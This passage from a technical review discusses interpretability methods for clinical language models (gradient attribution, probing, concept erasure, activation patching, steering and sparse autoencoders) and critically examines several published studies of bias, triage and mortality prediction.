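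A coding model gives one probability per code, but a researcher using a decoder first has to decide which probability to explain. For an exam question, this could be the probability of the chosen letter, but the ratio between the probabilities of two letters is often more informative. For example, a model might give option B a probability of 0.60 and option C 0.30, but only 0.40 and 0.20 without the word "naloxone". The word raised the probability of B by 0.20, but B is twice as likely as C with or without it, so the word does not explain why the model preferred B to C.

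For a written answer, the researcher can hold the text fixed and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

log p(answer | note) = Σ log p(token t | note, earlier tokens of the answer)

Gradients or deletions then show which words in the note made this answer more likely. Each word of the answer also depends on the answer's earlier words. Once the model has written "opioid", "overdose" becomes likely almost regardless of the note, so the scores for "overdose" may not reveal the influence of "naloxone" in the note. It is usually better to explain the first token that commits the model to a diagnosis.

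Attribution is harder when a model writes several paragraphs of reasoning before its answer. If the researcher holds the reasoning fixed, most of the credit may go to it rather than to the note. If the researcher deletes a word from the note and lets the model write again, the reasoning can change by chance, so the researcher needs repeated runs to isolate the effect of the word. This second method also works on closed models, but a long note can quickly require too many runs to be practical.

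Models can also state reasons for their answers, but these reasons are generated text too, and their faithfulness needs testing like that of any other explanation. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares how much each concept in a question affects the model's answer with how much the model's explanation implies it does. On 30 MedQA questions, GPT-3.5 had a faithfulness score of 0.50, with a 90% credible interval from 0.18 to 0.77, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were less faithful. Clinical test results tended to have large effects on the answers, but the explanations did not consistently reflect this. On one question, GPT-4o scored 0.13 and Claude scored −0.27. The sample is small and all three models are now old, so these figures are weak evidence about current systems, but a doctor should not assume that the reasons a model gives are the ones that determined its answer.

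## Testing whether the model uses the information a probe finds

A probe can perfectly decode information that the model does not use. Suppose a mortality model's last hidden state consists of two numbers, h₁, which encodes organ failure, and h₂, which encodes the patient's sex, and the final layer computes the risk score as 3h₁ + 0h₂. A probe can recover the patient's sex from h₂ without error, but changing h₂ does not change the score.

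A fine-tuned model is likely to retain information it doesn't use for its task, because pre-training teaches it to encode anything that helps predict words. For example, a patient's sex helps predict "he" or "she" in the next sentence, and the model may still encode it in every layer after fine-tuning for a task where sex makes no difference. Only an intervention on the hidden states can show whether the model uses this information.

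### Erasing a direction

One intervention is to remove the property from the hidden states. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this in four steps:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove the probe's direction from every hidden state. For a single direction w of length 1, the new hidden state is h − (w·h)w.
3. Train a new probe on the edited hidden states, and repeat until no probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common class.
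4. Pass the edited hidden states to the rest of the model and measure the change in its output.

The removal is repeated because the classes usually still differ along other directions after the first one is removed. Any damage to the hidden states might hurt the model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The table gives results for BERT, whose hidden states each have 768 numbers. Before any erasure, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly because the word itself was visible in the input in this test.

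| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common class (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Named entity type | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

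Erasing parts of speech hurt BERT's word prediction far more than removing random directions did, which is good evidence that BERT uses parts of speech to predict words. The probe also found phrase starts easily, but erasing them did not hurt prediction. Across six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much erasing the property hurt prediction (a correlation of 0.085). The dependency result is hard to interpret because erasing dependencies removed 738 of the hidden state's 768 directions, and removing any 738 would leave very little information.

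The result for phrase starts also depends on the task. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, as in pre-training, erasing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, compared with 57.5% after random removal. The effect is small, but it would not have shown up in a test on visible words alone.

Erasure can give misleading results because it may remove more than the intended property. In clinical notes, the directions that separate men from women may also carry information about prostate cancer and pregnancy. If erasing them changes a mortality prediction, the model may have lost information about a diagnosis, not just about sex. Elazar and colleagues checked for this problem by supplying the correct labels as extra input and retraining the output layer. For parts of speech, accuracy recovered from 12.3% to 92.7%. As a wrong-concept control, a researcher could also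 erase a different property, such as document type, in the same way and check that the mortality predictions change less.

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated probes with a formula. It proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, as measured by the usual training losses, exactly when every class has the same average hidden state. The smallest edit that achieves this is

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

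Here μ is the average hidden state, and W rescales the hidden states so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. P keeps only the part that correlates with the property, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that this method removes at most one direction for a yes/no property, whereas Elazar and colleagues removed 36 directions for phrase starts.

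The guarantee does not cover nonlinear probes or the nonlinear layers that follow, which may still recover the information. Even a linear score can remain informative when measured by AUROC, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also notes. Suppose three men all score 0 along some direction and three women score −1, −1 and 2. Both averages are 0, but a random man scores higher than a random woman two times in three, so the AUROC is 0.67.

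Equal averages over all patients can also hide differences within groups. If men score higher than women among survivors and lower among patients who died, the two differences can cancel out. LEACE would then change nothing, although a probe could still decode sex within each group. Attention can also bring the property back from tokens or layers that the researcher did not edit, so *LEACE* proposes erasing it at every layer in turn.

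### Patching two vignettes

Activation patching, which swaps in a hidden state from a run on another text, works best when the two texts differ in one respect. In this invented pair, only the patient's sex differs:

- "A 58-year-old man has chest pain and nausea. The most likely diagnosis is"
- "A 58-year-old woman has chest pain and nausea. The most likely diagnosis is"

The researcher first runs a decoder on both vignettes, saves the hidden states, and records the score for "angina" minus the score for "anxiety", before the softmax. Say this difference is 3.0 for the man and 1.0 for the woman. The researcher then runs the woman's vignette again, but at layer 12 replaces the hidden state of "woman" with that of "man" and lets the later layers continue as usual. If the difference rises to 2.5, then

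patching effect = (patched − woman) / (man − woman) = (2.5 − 1.0) / (3.0 − 1.0) = 0.75

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it reproduced the man's result. Repeating the patch at every layer and token shows where the difference between the vignettes affects the answer.

Two regions of the map are uninformative. Patching "woman" in the first layers is almost the same as retyping the word. Patching the last position in the final layers copies the finished answer from the other run, so an effect near 1 there is not evidence about how the model uses sex. The informative layers are in between, where the effect moves from the word to the last position. Patching "58-year-old" is a useful check for programming errors. It should have no effect, because in a decoder the tokens before the changed word have identical hidden states in both runs.

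A good control adds a random vector of the same length as the difference between the two hidden states. Another control takes the replacement hidden state from a vignette about a different woman, which should change the answer little if the effect comes from the patient's sex. As with probes, the researcher should choose the layer and token using some pairs of vignettes and report the effect on other pairs.

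In longer notes, a patch may appear to fail because the model can recover the patient's sex from a later phrase such as "her husband". The effect also becomes unstable when the two original results are close. With differences of 1.1 and 1.0, a patch that shifts the score by 0.7 has an effect of 0.7/0.1 = 7.

### Gender and race in OLMo

In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) used patching to study the open decoder OLMo-7B-Instruct. When they asked the model to invent patients, 98% of those with sarcoidosis and 94% of those with multiple sclerosis were female, compared with about 64% and 76% of real patients in the United States.

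They took the output of the feed-forward step (the MLP) for the word "Male" in "The patient is Male" and patched it into prompts that asked for a vignette but did not mention gender. They scored each layer and token by how far the patch raised the probability of "Male":

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

Across six conditions, the strongest effect was at layer 18, on the last token of the condition's name. Patching only that position did not flip the patient's gender at normal strength, but multiplying the patched values by two or more made every patient with sarcoidosis or multiple sclerosis male. The text was still about as predictable under another model, Llama-3.1-8B, so the edit had not simply broken the patched model.

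Two further tests make it unlikely that the model was copying the word "Male" rather than using an idea of gender. A patch from "prostate" in a prompt about prostate cancer also made every patient male when scaled up. Outside medicine, the same patch changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about nurses, secretaries and similar occupations, with a strength chosen on 20 other sentences. A patch from "preeclampsia" raised the share of women among colon cancer patients from 8% to 96% without scaling.

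Race was harder to locate than gender. OLMo described 74% of hepatitis B patients as Asian and 69% of sarcoidosis patients as Black. Patches affected race at several tokens, in layer 4 as well as layers 18 to 20, but patching a single layer changed race less reliably than it had changed gender. Patching up to 11 neighbouring layers together worked better. Ahsan and colleagues conclude that gender is highly localised and race is more spread out. The gender result shows that inserting a signal at layer 18 is enough to change the output. Other parts of the model might also carry gender, and a doubled signal may be stronger than any that ordinary text produces.

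They then tested whether the same approach would change clinical judgements. They took 1,000 hospital courses of women with anxiety from MIMIC-derived records, removed the gendered words and asked OLMo whether each patient was at risk of depression. This time they patched the full hidden state of "Male" or "Female" into the last token of the prompt. They chose the layer and strength on 100 validation cases. For race, they patched in "White" or "Black".

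| Comparison | Difference in patients flagged, by patching | Difference when the prompt states the group |
|---|---|---|
| Female minus male | 3.5 points (±2.2) | 3.6 points |
| Black minus white | 8.25 points (±5.8) | 4.3 points |

The gender results agree closely. This may be partly because some prompts told OLMo to begin its answer with the patient's gender. Once it has written "Male", that word can influence the rest of the answer as a word in the prompt would. For race, the patched difference is nearly twice as large. Ahsan and colleagues argue that patching can reveal implicit biases that explicit prompts hide, but the doubled hidden state might also exaggerate the bias. The result also varied widely between prompts. Testing a random vector of the same length would help separate these explanations.

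In a second task, OLMo listed possible diagnoses for a teaching case. Patching in a different gender shifted the average rank of the correct diagnosis by 0.24 places (p = 0.004), and patching in a different race shifted it by 0.08 (p = 0.02). Each comparison used 500 lists for a single case, so the p-values are evidence of a shift for that patient but not for others.

### Steering a triage model

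With a chosen direction v, steering changes the hidden state to

h′ = h + αv

where α is the strength. Erasure and steering are closely related. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering to delete a concept is a special case of LEACE, for hidden states with a mean of zero and equal, uncorrelated variance in every direction.

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering could make a model act on information that a probe had found. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B a set of 400 patient messages and vignettes, 144 of which described a hazard such as an overdose or an obstetric emergency. A probe separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's replies flagged only 45% of the hazards. The paper calls this a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and action.

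The gap is smaller than that. AUROC and sensitivity are different measures, and the keyword search that scored the replies missed many valid warnings. A better search raised the measured sensitivity to 73%. The probe could also score well without recognizing hazards, because hazards made up 66% of the physician-written vignettes but only 6% of the real messages. Telling the two sets apart would by itself give an AUROC of about 0.83.

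To steer the model, Basu and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state of missed hazards from that of detected ones and added the result to the last token's hidden state at layer 23. At strength 1, this corrected 5 of the 79 missed hazards and lost 5 of the 65 detected ones, while a random direction corrected 7 and lost 7. At strength 5, the chosen direction gained a net 10 cases and the random one lost a net 6, so the direction seems to matter. The best result came at strength 10, with 19 corrected and 4 lost, but the researchers ran out of computing time for the random control.

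Even the best result may overstate how well the method works, because the direction was derived from the same cases used to test it. The counts also leave out harmless cases, where steering towards urgent advice could cause false alarms. The better keyword search recognised about 40 of the 79 "missed" hazards, so the direction may partly reflect how the model phrases a warning. If so, steering could have changed only the wording in some of the cases counted as corrected.

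The study's results on another model, Steerling-8B, show most clearly why controls are needed. This model routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts. Switching off the 20 concepts most associated with a hazard corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards and lost 25 of 47 detected ones, while switching off random concepts corrected 26 and lost 29. Without this control, a researcher might have tried to explain why suppressing hazard concepts corrects missed hazards.

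### Triage errors and multiple choice

The wording of a question can change a triage result without any edit to the model's hidden states. In one benchmark, a language model that had to choose from fixed options recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, gave three open decoders 60 vignettes based on that benchmark. Each prompt had two versions with the same clinical text. One ended with four options, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department, and the other let the model reply in its own words. Two other language models judged the free-text replies.

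| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, multiple choice | 55.0% | 81.7% | 75.0% |
| Accuracy, free text | 71.7% | 71.7% | 68.3% |
| Accuracy, multiple choice with shuffled letters | 69.8% | 78.9% | 72.8% |
| AUROC for emergencies on vignette tokens, choice / free | 0.954 / 0.962 | 0.993 / 0.994 | 0.999 / 1.000 |
| AUROC for emergencies at the last position, choice / free | 0.871 / 0.879 | 0.836 / 0.796 | 0.525 / 0.485 |

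The smallest model did worse with multiple choice and the other two did better, though the difference for Qwen could easily be chance (p = 0.45, compared with 0.031 for each Gemma model). Most disagreements between formats were by one level of urgency. The 4B model often chose "see my doctor in the next few weeks" when the correct answer was 24 to 48 hours. Its gap between formats nearly disappeared across the 23 other assignments of letters to options, so the original layout explains most of the loss. The model tended to pick the same advice whichever letter it was assigned, so it was not simply favouring one letter.

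Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked whether the format changes how the model represents the patient or how it turns that representation into an answer. They favour the second explanation because emergencies could be decoded equally well from the vignette in both formats. But this result was almost inevitable because, as they acknowledge, the options came after the vignette and so could not affect its hidden states.

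Their evidence from the last position, where the model chooses its first token, is more informative but still indirect. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few learned features, and estimated how much each feature directly raised or lowered each letter's score. In the Gemma models, features that peaked on the multiple-choice instructions accounted for over 91% of the total estimated effect. Three features that respond to medical text contributed nothing because they were inactive at that position. A separate tool that describes hidden states in words also identified the quiz format as the main subject there in all 60 cases, and medicine as secondary.

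None of this shows that the model has lost the clinical information. Emergencies became harder to decode at the last position in free text too, so that drop cannot explain the difference between formats. Qwen's probe fell to chance there, but the model still chose an acceptable option 75% of the time, which suggests the probe missed information the model was using. The probe used sparse autoencoder features, which failed to reproduce about a third of Qwen's hidden state.

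The interventions had little effect. In the 4B model, removing the three features most closely aligned with the format difference changed none of the 60 answers. Steering against that difference changed two, and both new answers were still acceptable. These null results are weak because the edits were small. The removal changed the hidden states by about 0.4% of their length on average, and the strongest steering changed them by about 7%. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore treat their features as signs of medical content, not as controls for the model's behaviour. They plan to patch hidden states between the two formats.

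### Removing layers and mapping medical knowledge

Removing a layer is the crudest intervention. The researcher passes each hidden state on unchanged, so that h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1), and checks how much worse the answers get. They may get much worse even if the layer holds no medical knowledge, because later layers receive input unlike anything in training and the model may produce gibberish on any subject. To control for this, the researcher removes the same layer and tests the model on non-medical questions of similar difficulty. A small decline is also ambiguous because other layers may compensate. Replacing a layer's contribution with its average over many texts, as Hsu and colleagues did with attention heads, disrupts the model less than deleting it.

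In *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025) combined layer removal with three other methods. They studied Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, MedGemma 27B, Qwen 32B and GPT-OSS 120B. They also patched each layer's outputs between prompts, computed how sensitive the answer was to the layer's weights, and projected its hidden states with UMAP, which reduces vectors to a few dimensions in a way meant to keep close neighbours together. The paper's maps show which layers scored highest for age, symptoms, diseases, drugs and doses.

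| Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Gemma and MedGemma deteriorate most when they lose a layer | Intervention: layer removal |
| Patching succeeds more often in GPT-OSS, Gemma and MedGemma | Intervention: patching |
| Llama processes most medical knowledge in the first half of its layers | All four methods combined |
| Llama separates ages below 18 from adult ages | UMAP projection |
| Late stages of a disease return towards the healthy stage | UMAP projection |
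| Llama groups drugs by medical specialty more than by mechanism | Cluster scores on UMAP projections |
| Gemma's and MedGemma's hidden states collapse in the middle layers and later recover | UMAP projection |

The interventions behind the maps are less precise than the maps suggest. GPT-4o scored the damage from layer removal from 1 (no change) to 10 (gibberish), so the score mixes medical errors with general breakdown. The test for age used a question about how long people live around the world, and the answer hardly depends on how the model represents a patient's age. The patching effects for drug doses averaged 7.3 in Qwen's best layer and 4.2 in GPT-OSS's, with standard deviations above 11, although the measure should normally lie between 0 and 1. This is probably because the two original runs differed only slightly.

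The maps also mark layers above the 75th percentile for three of the four methods. Some layers will pass that threshold even if a method measures only noise. Agreement between methods would be more convincing if it exceeded the agreement that randomly placed intervals produce. Llama's map points to the first half of the model, while most analyses of Qwen and GPT-OSS point to the second half, so the result does not generalise even across these five models.

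Findings from projections require even more caution, because UMAP can distort large distances and create apparent gaps. The drug clusters are also weak. On a scale from −1 to 1, Llama's best clustering scores were 0.19 ± 0.13 for specialty and 0.07 ± 0.08 for mechanism.

The circular pattern in disease progression may come from grammar. The prompts described nine stages in one sentence each, and the first was "Someone is healthy with no symptoms". For Parkinson's disease, the stage closest to the first in most layers was the seventh, "Someone is unable to walk without assistance", which is the next stage whose sentence begins with "Someone is". Rewriting all nine sentences with the same structure would test this explanation.

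Marinescu and colleagues suggest that developers use the maps to choose which layers to fine-tune, or which to edit when removing a bias. The maps do not yet justify that choice. A developer could test them by fine-tuning the recommended layers in one copy of the model and the same number of other layers in a second copy, then comparing the two on new medical questions.

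## Finding clinical features with sparse autoencoders

Probing, erasure and patching all start with a property the researcher has chosen, such as the patient's sex or the presence of an emergency, so they can miss properties that the model relies on but nobody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large dictionary of features from unlabelled text, and the researcher then works out what each feature responds to.

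### The dictionary and the sparsity rule

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns a hidden state h into a list of feature values z, most of which are zero. The decoder multiplies each value by that feature's direction and adds up the results:

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

The directions d₁ to d_m form the dictionary, and b is a constant offset. There are usually far more directions than numbers in the hidden state. Training minimises

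‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Ω(z)

averaged over many tokens. The first term is the reconstruction error. Ω penalises solutions that use many features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In an invented example, hidden states have two numbers and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0) for heart failure, (0, 1) for kidney failure, and (0.6, 0.8) for both together (cardiorenal syndrome). The SAE can rebuild the hidden state (1.2, 1.6) from the first two features, with values of 1.2 and 1.6, or from the third alone, with a value of 2. A sparsity rule favours the third because it uses one feature instead of two.

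The oldest rule penalises the sum of the feature values, here 2.8 against 2. It also shrinks values that should stay unchanged. With λ = 0.4, the best value for the third feature is 1.8, even though 2 would rebuild the hidden state exactly. The TopK rule avoids this by keeping a fixed number of the largest values and setting the rest to zero, while JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. The number TopK keeps can matter a great deal, and nobody knows the right number for a real language model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, cites a test on synthetic data with known features. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them when it kept 20 values per input but only 23.4% when it kept 50.

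In the example, the heart-failure feature is zero for a patient who has heart failure because the combined feature represents the heart failure instead. Researchers call this absorption. Because of it, a feature value of zero is not evidence that the information is missing from the hidden state.

Training a probe for cardiorenal syndrome requires labelled notes. An SAE can be trained without labels, and researchers can use its dictionary of features to study many later questions, but training it takes much more text. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* trained its SAEs on about 410 million tokens from MIMIC notes. Researchers can also use a dictionary trained on general text, or adapt one to clinical text, as O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby did in *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025).

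### How features get names

To name a feature, researchers usually collect the passages where its value is highest and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. The description is a hypothesis, which they can test by checking whether it predicts the feature's value on new passages, including ones that look similar but should not activate the feature.

Names that have not been tested this way can be badly wrong. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* lists "COPD exacerbation", a sudden worsening of chronic lung disease, among the features that most increase predicted mortality. Its appendix describes this feature as the worsening of any symptom. The sample passage mentions a temperature above 101.5, worsening pain and drainage, which reads like discharge instructions on when to call a doctor. The name came from a step in which the language model chose ICD codes from a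 list retrieved with its own keywords. This ensures that the code exists, but it may still not fit the feature.

The appendix also lists a feature that pushes predictions towards death more strongly than any feature in the main table. It responds to a soft abdomen, which is a normal examination finding. By omitting this feature, the main table makes the model look more clinically sensible than the full results do.

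Automated scores for feature descriptions can also fail to distinguish trained language models from untrained ones. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs trained on randomly initialised models scored about as well as SAEs trained on trained ones in several settings. As with probes, a good score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score for an untrained model.

### Seventeen disease chapters

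Vaidyanathan and colleagues used ICD codes to interpret features, rather than descriptions written by a language model. They ran 8,617 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries, labelled with 17 disease chapters, through five Qwen and six Gemma open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. For each chapter, they used half the notes to find the single feature that best separated that chapter from the rest, then tested it on the other half.

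At the best layer, single features reached an average AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models. A logistic probe on the full hidden state reached 0.90 to 0.93 in 10 of the 11 models. A single feature came strikingly close to the probe, but the researchers used labels to pick it from a dictionary of 16,384 to 131,072 features, so this experiment needed labels just as a probe does.

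The notes still contained their discharge diagnoses, so the features might have been responding to disease names. Vaidyanathan and colleagues took the ten best features for each chapter and counted how many were active on other kinds of text. In the Qwen models, a bare diagnosis such as "acute myocardial infarction" activated 2.0 to 2.7 of the ten on average, and a note from the neighbouring chapter activated 0.3 to 0.6. They conclude that the features respond to a patient's clinical situation rather than to vocabulary.

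The test does not rule out a large role for vocabulary, because a full note mentions a disease, its drugs and its complications many times. Removing the diagnosis section or adding a word-count baseline would be more informative, but the paper reports neither. The neighbouring-chapter figure is also hard to reconcile with the AUROC. If a feature is active in every note of its own chapter, as the paper states, and in at most 6% of notes in the neighbouring chapter, it separates the two with an AUROC of at least 0.94. Distant chapters should be easier to separate, yet the best features scored no more than 0.92 against all other chapters.

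The directions partly transferred to questions written by patients. Without refitting, they separated the chapters with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.82 in the Qwen models.

### Steering towards the right chapter

To steer a model, Vaidyanathan and colleagues combined many features into one direction per chapter. They averaged the feature values of notes inside and outside the chapter, subtracted, and passed the result through the dictionary D:

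v = D (mean z inside − mean z outside)

The decoder is linear, so v is also the difference between the average reconstructed hidden states of the two groups. It differs from an ordinary difference of means only by what the SAE failed to reconstruct. In one of the paper's checks, a new SAE trained on the medical model II-Medical-8B produced chapter directions similar to those from the original SAE, with an average cosine of 0.835. Two SAEs that reconstruct the hidden states well would give similar directions even if they shared no individual features, so this check provides little evidence about whether the features are stable.

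In the main experiment, each model chose the chapter of a note's primary diagnosis from 17 lettered options. The researchers added the direction of the correct chapter to the last token's hidden state. They chose the layer and strength on half the notes and measured the effect on the other half. The last column shows this effect minus the average effect of random directions of the same length.

| Model | Layer | Probability of the correct letter before steering | Change | Change minus random directions |
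|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 23 | 0.376 | +0.069 | +0.044 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 19 | 0.465 | +0.052 | +0.033 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 32 | 0.422 | +0.069 | +0.094 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 54 | 0.581 | +0.041 | +0.057 |
| II-Medical-8B | 24 | 0.111 | +0.078 | +0.064 |
| Gemma-3-4B, pre-trained | 8 | 0.099 | +0.006 | +0.041 |
| Gemma-3-4B, instruction-tuned | 8 | 0.443 | +0.015 | +0.011 |
| MedGemma-4B | 6 | 0.483 | +0.006 | −0.003 |
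| Gemma-3-27B, pre-trained | 5 | 0.321 | +0.002 | +0.033 |
| Gemma-3-27B, instruction-tuned | 2 | 0.553 | +0.001 | 0.000 |
| MedGemma-27B | 11 | 0.496 | +0.019 | +0.025 |

The paper concludes that all 11 models use these directions causally. The evidence is reasonable for the Qwen models but weak for several Gemma models. For both general 27-billion-parameter Gemma models, the confidence interval for the change includes zero. In MedGemma-4B and the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-27B, the correct direction did no better than random ones. The paper attributes the MedGemma-4B result to its dictionary, which came from the general Gemma model. But MedGemma-27B responded even though its dictionary was also borrowed, and the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-27B failed to respond with its own dictionary.

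The last column can also overstate how well the method works. In the pre-trained Gemma-3-27B, the correct direction barely changed the answer, but random directions lowered the correct letter's probability by 0.032, which accounts for most of the +0.033.

Even the larger effects are modest, given that the researchers supplied the answer by choosing the correct chapter's direction. The prompt may also have left extra room for improvement, because from the seventh option on it pairs chapter names with the wrong ICD-9 code ranges. For example, it lists 390–459, the range for circulatory disease, beside the sense organs.

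Other controls tested whether the direction simply favoured a particular answer letter. In Qwen3-8B, the chapter directions were nearly perpendicular to the directions that raise each letter's score, and adding those letter directions did not reproduce the effect. The paper also describes controls with shuffled chapter labels and with a wrong chapter's direction, but gives no figures for either on this task.

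A second experiment steered three models while each wrote free-text diagnoses for 1,624 notes. Steering with the correct chapter's direction produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per hundred notes, while random directions did not help and directions for the wrong chapters reduced the number. A hospital could often choose the chapter in advance because it usually knows which department is using the model, but it could also just state the department in the prompt. In the multiple-choice task, telling the model that it was the matching kind of specialist raised accuracy by 2.9 to 11.2 points.

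The SAE-based direction worked better than the ordinary difference of means in every comparison that Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran. At layer 25 of Qwen3-8B, the largest gains were 0.038 and 0.003. Outside medicine, Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a benchmark for controlling a model's output language in which the ordinary difference of means scored higher, at 84.5 compared with 42.3 for the SAE version, though the two methods used different layers.

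Steering worked best at different layers from those where the chapters were easiest to decode. In Qwen3-8B, going from the weakest to the strongest injection changed the correct letter's probability by 0.022 near the layers with the highest AUROC, but by 0.283 at other layers with nearly the same AUROC. The best gain in this model was 0.069, so most of the 0.283 must come from injections that lowered the probability. The result still supports the view that a high decoding score does not identify the layer to edit.

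Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that steering works best in the second half of the network because that is where the model turns its computation into an answer. This fits the results for the five Qwen models but not the six Gemma models, where the best layers were between 2 and 11 out of at least 34.

### Two raters and 38 cases

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested whether chapter directions predict which answers clinicians prefer. Qwen3.5-27B answered orthopaedic questions from HealthBench, a public set of health conversations, under three conditions: with no assigned role, as a matching specialist, and as a specialist in an unrelated field. A senior orthopaedic resident and a junior medical student compared the answers in pairs without knowing the conditions. The team excluded three cases that asked about specific publications, which left 38 cases and 228 judgements, 34 of them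 ties.

For each token in an answer, the researchers measured how far the hidden state pointed towards the musculoskeletal chapter, compared with the average of all 17 chapters. They averaged these values to score the answer, and predicted in advance that the raters would prefer the answer with the higher score.

| Judgements, without ties | Agreement with the prediction | p-value |
|---|---|---|
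| All 194 | 55.7% | 0.13 |
| The 97 with the largest score gaps | 66.0% | 0.002 |
| The 50 with the largest score gaps | 76.0% | 0.0003 |

The overall result could easily be chance. The rise with the size of the gap is more interesting, but the study's protocol lists planned breakdowns by type of comparison and by model, not by gap, so the 76% is best treated as exploratory. The p-values also assume independent judgements, but both raters judged the same pairs and each case supplied three pairs.

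A simple rule based on the prompts does better overall. The raters preferred no role to the unrelated specialist by 50 to 20, no role to the matching specialist by 41 to 23, and the matching specialist to the unrelated one by 36 to 24. Ranking no role first, the matching specialist second and the unrelated specialist last agrees with 127 of the 194 judgements, or 65%. This ranking has an advantage because it was derived from the same judgements. But one might have guessed without them that a model told to be a haematologist would give worse orthopaedic advice than one with no role. For that comparison, the guess is right 71% of the time and the chapter score 64%.

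The raters' comments help explain the preferences. The unrelated specialist skewed answers towards its own field, for instance by overemphasising cancer and blood disorders in a case of back pain. The matching specialist invented vital signs for a progress note. A score for how orthopaedic an answer sounds might detect the first problem but probably not the second.

### Removing formatting features from a mortality model

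If a model predicts death partly from line breaks and templates, an SAE can be used to remove those signals during training. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* does this with a method called CAST. It uses 49,832 discharge notes from 39,705 MIMIC-IV patients, and about 1,830 of the notes preceded a death within 30 days. The encoders are ClinicalBERT, which accepts 512 tokens at a time, and Clinical-Longformer, which accepts 4,096. Both had further pre-training on MIMIC notes.

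The method has four steps:

1. Train an SAE with 8,192 features on one layer of the encoder, keeping 64 active per token.
2. Show Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the ten strongest passages for each feature, and ask it to describe the feature, assign it to a category and decide whether it relates to mortality.
3. Repeat the labelling three times, and mark a feature for removal only if every run calls it a formatting or de-identification artefact unrelated to mortality.
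4. Freeze the encoder up to the SAE's layer and fine-tune the later layers on hidden states without the marked features.

The edit at each token is

h′ = h − Σ z_j d_j

where the sum runs over the marked features. Everything the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in the hidden state, which is a sensible precaution. Replacing h with its reconstruction would mix the effect of removing the features with the effect of reconstruction errors.

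Requiring three matching labels is also cautious, since only 44 to 51% of the features labelled as artefacts in at least one run met that standard. But agreement between runs of the same model measures only its consistency, and no clinician checked the labels. Gemini also labelled 71 to 80% of all features as related to mortality, so it seems to have applied that label very freely.

The table shows one version of CAST for each encoder. "Text removal" deletes the artefacts from the notes before ordinary fine-tuning. The area under the precision-recall curve is a better measure than AUROC for rare outcomes.

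| Encoder and method | F1 at a cut-off of 0.5 | F1 at the best validation cut-off | AUROC | Precision-recall area | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, fine-tuned | 0.260 | 0.294 | 0.832 | 0.231 | 0.225 |
| ClinicalBERT, text removal | 0.247 | 0.300 | 0.855 | 0.245 | 0.295 |
| ClinicalBERT, CAST at layer 11 | 0.296 | 0.300 | 0.858 | 0.246 | 0.215 |
| Longformer, fine-tuned | 0.203 | 0.279 | 0.856 | 0.243 | 0.329 |
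| Longformer, text removal | 0.304 | 0.284 | 0.837 | 0.230 | 0.313 |
| Longformer, CAST at layer 8 | 0.323 | 0.307 | 0.853 | 0.252 | 0.222 |

CAST's clearest gains are in F1 at a cut-off of 0.5, but these depend heavily on calibration. Training gave each death about 26 times the weight of a survival, which inflates the predicted risks, so a cut-off of 0.5 flags many patients who survive. CAST usually inflated the risks less than fine-tuning did. The paper's significance tests include eight comparisons between the two. CAST did not significantly improve F1 in any of them once each model had its own cut-off, nor did it significantly improve the area under the precision-recall curve. It significantly improved AUROC in four. Calibration error fell in seven, though Platt scaling might have achieved much the same with less effort.

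For ClinicalBERT at layer 11, deleting the artefacts from the text matched CAST on every measure except F1 at 0.5 and calibration. Text removal was less consistent elsewhere. All models used a single random seed, and the tests resampled only the patients, so the p-values do not account for variation between training runs. GPT-4, an old model with no training on this task, had an F1 of 0.324, equal to CAST's best result.

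CAST also scores how much each remaining feature contributed to a prediction:

A_j = Σ z_j(t) × (g(t) · d_j)

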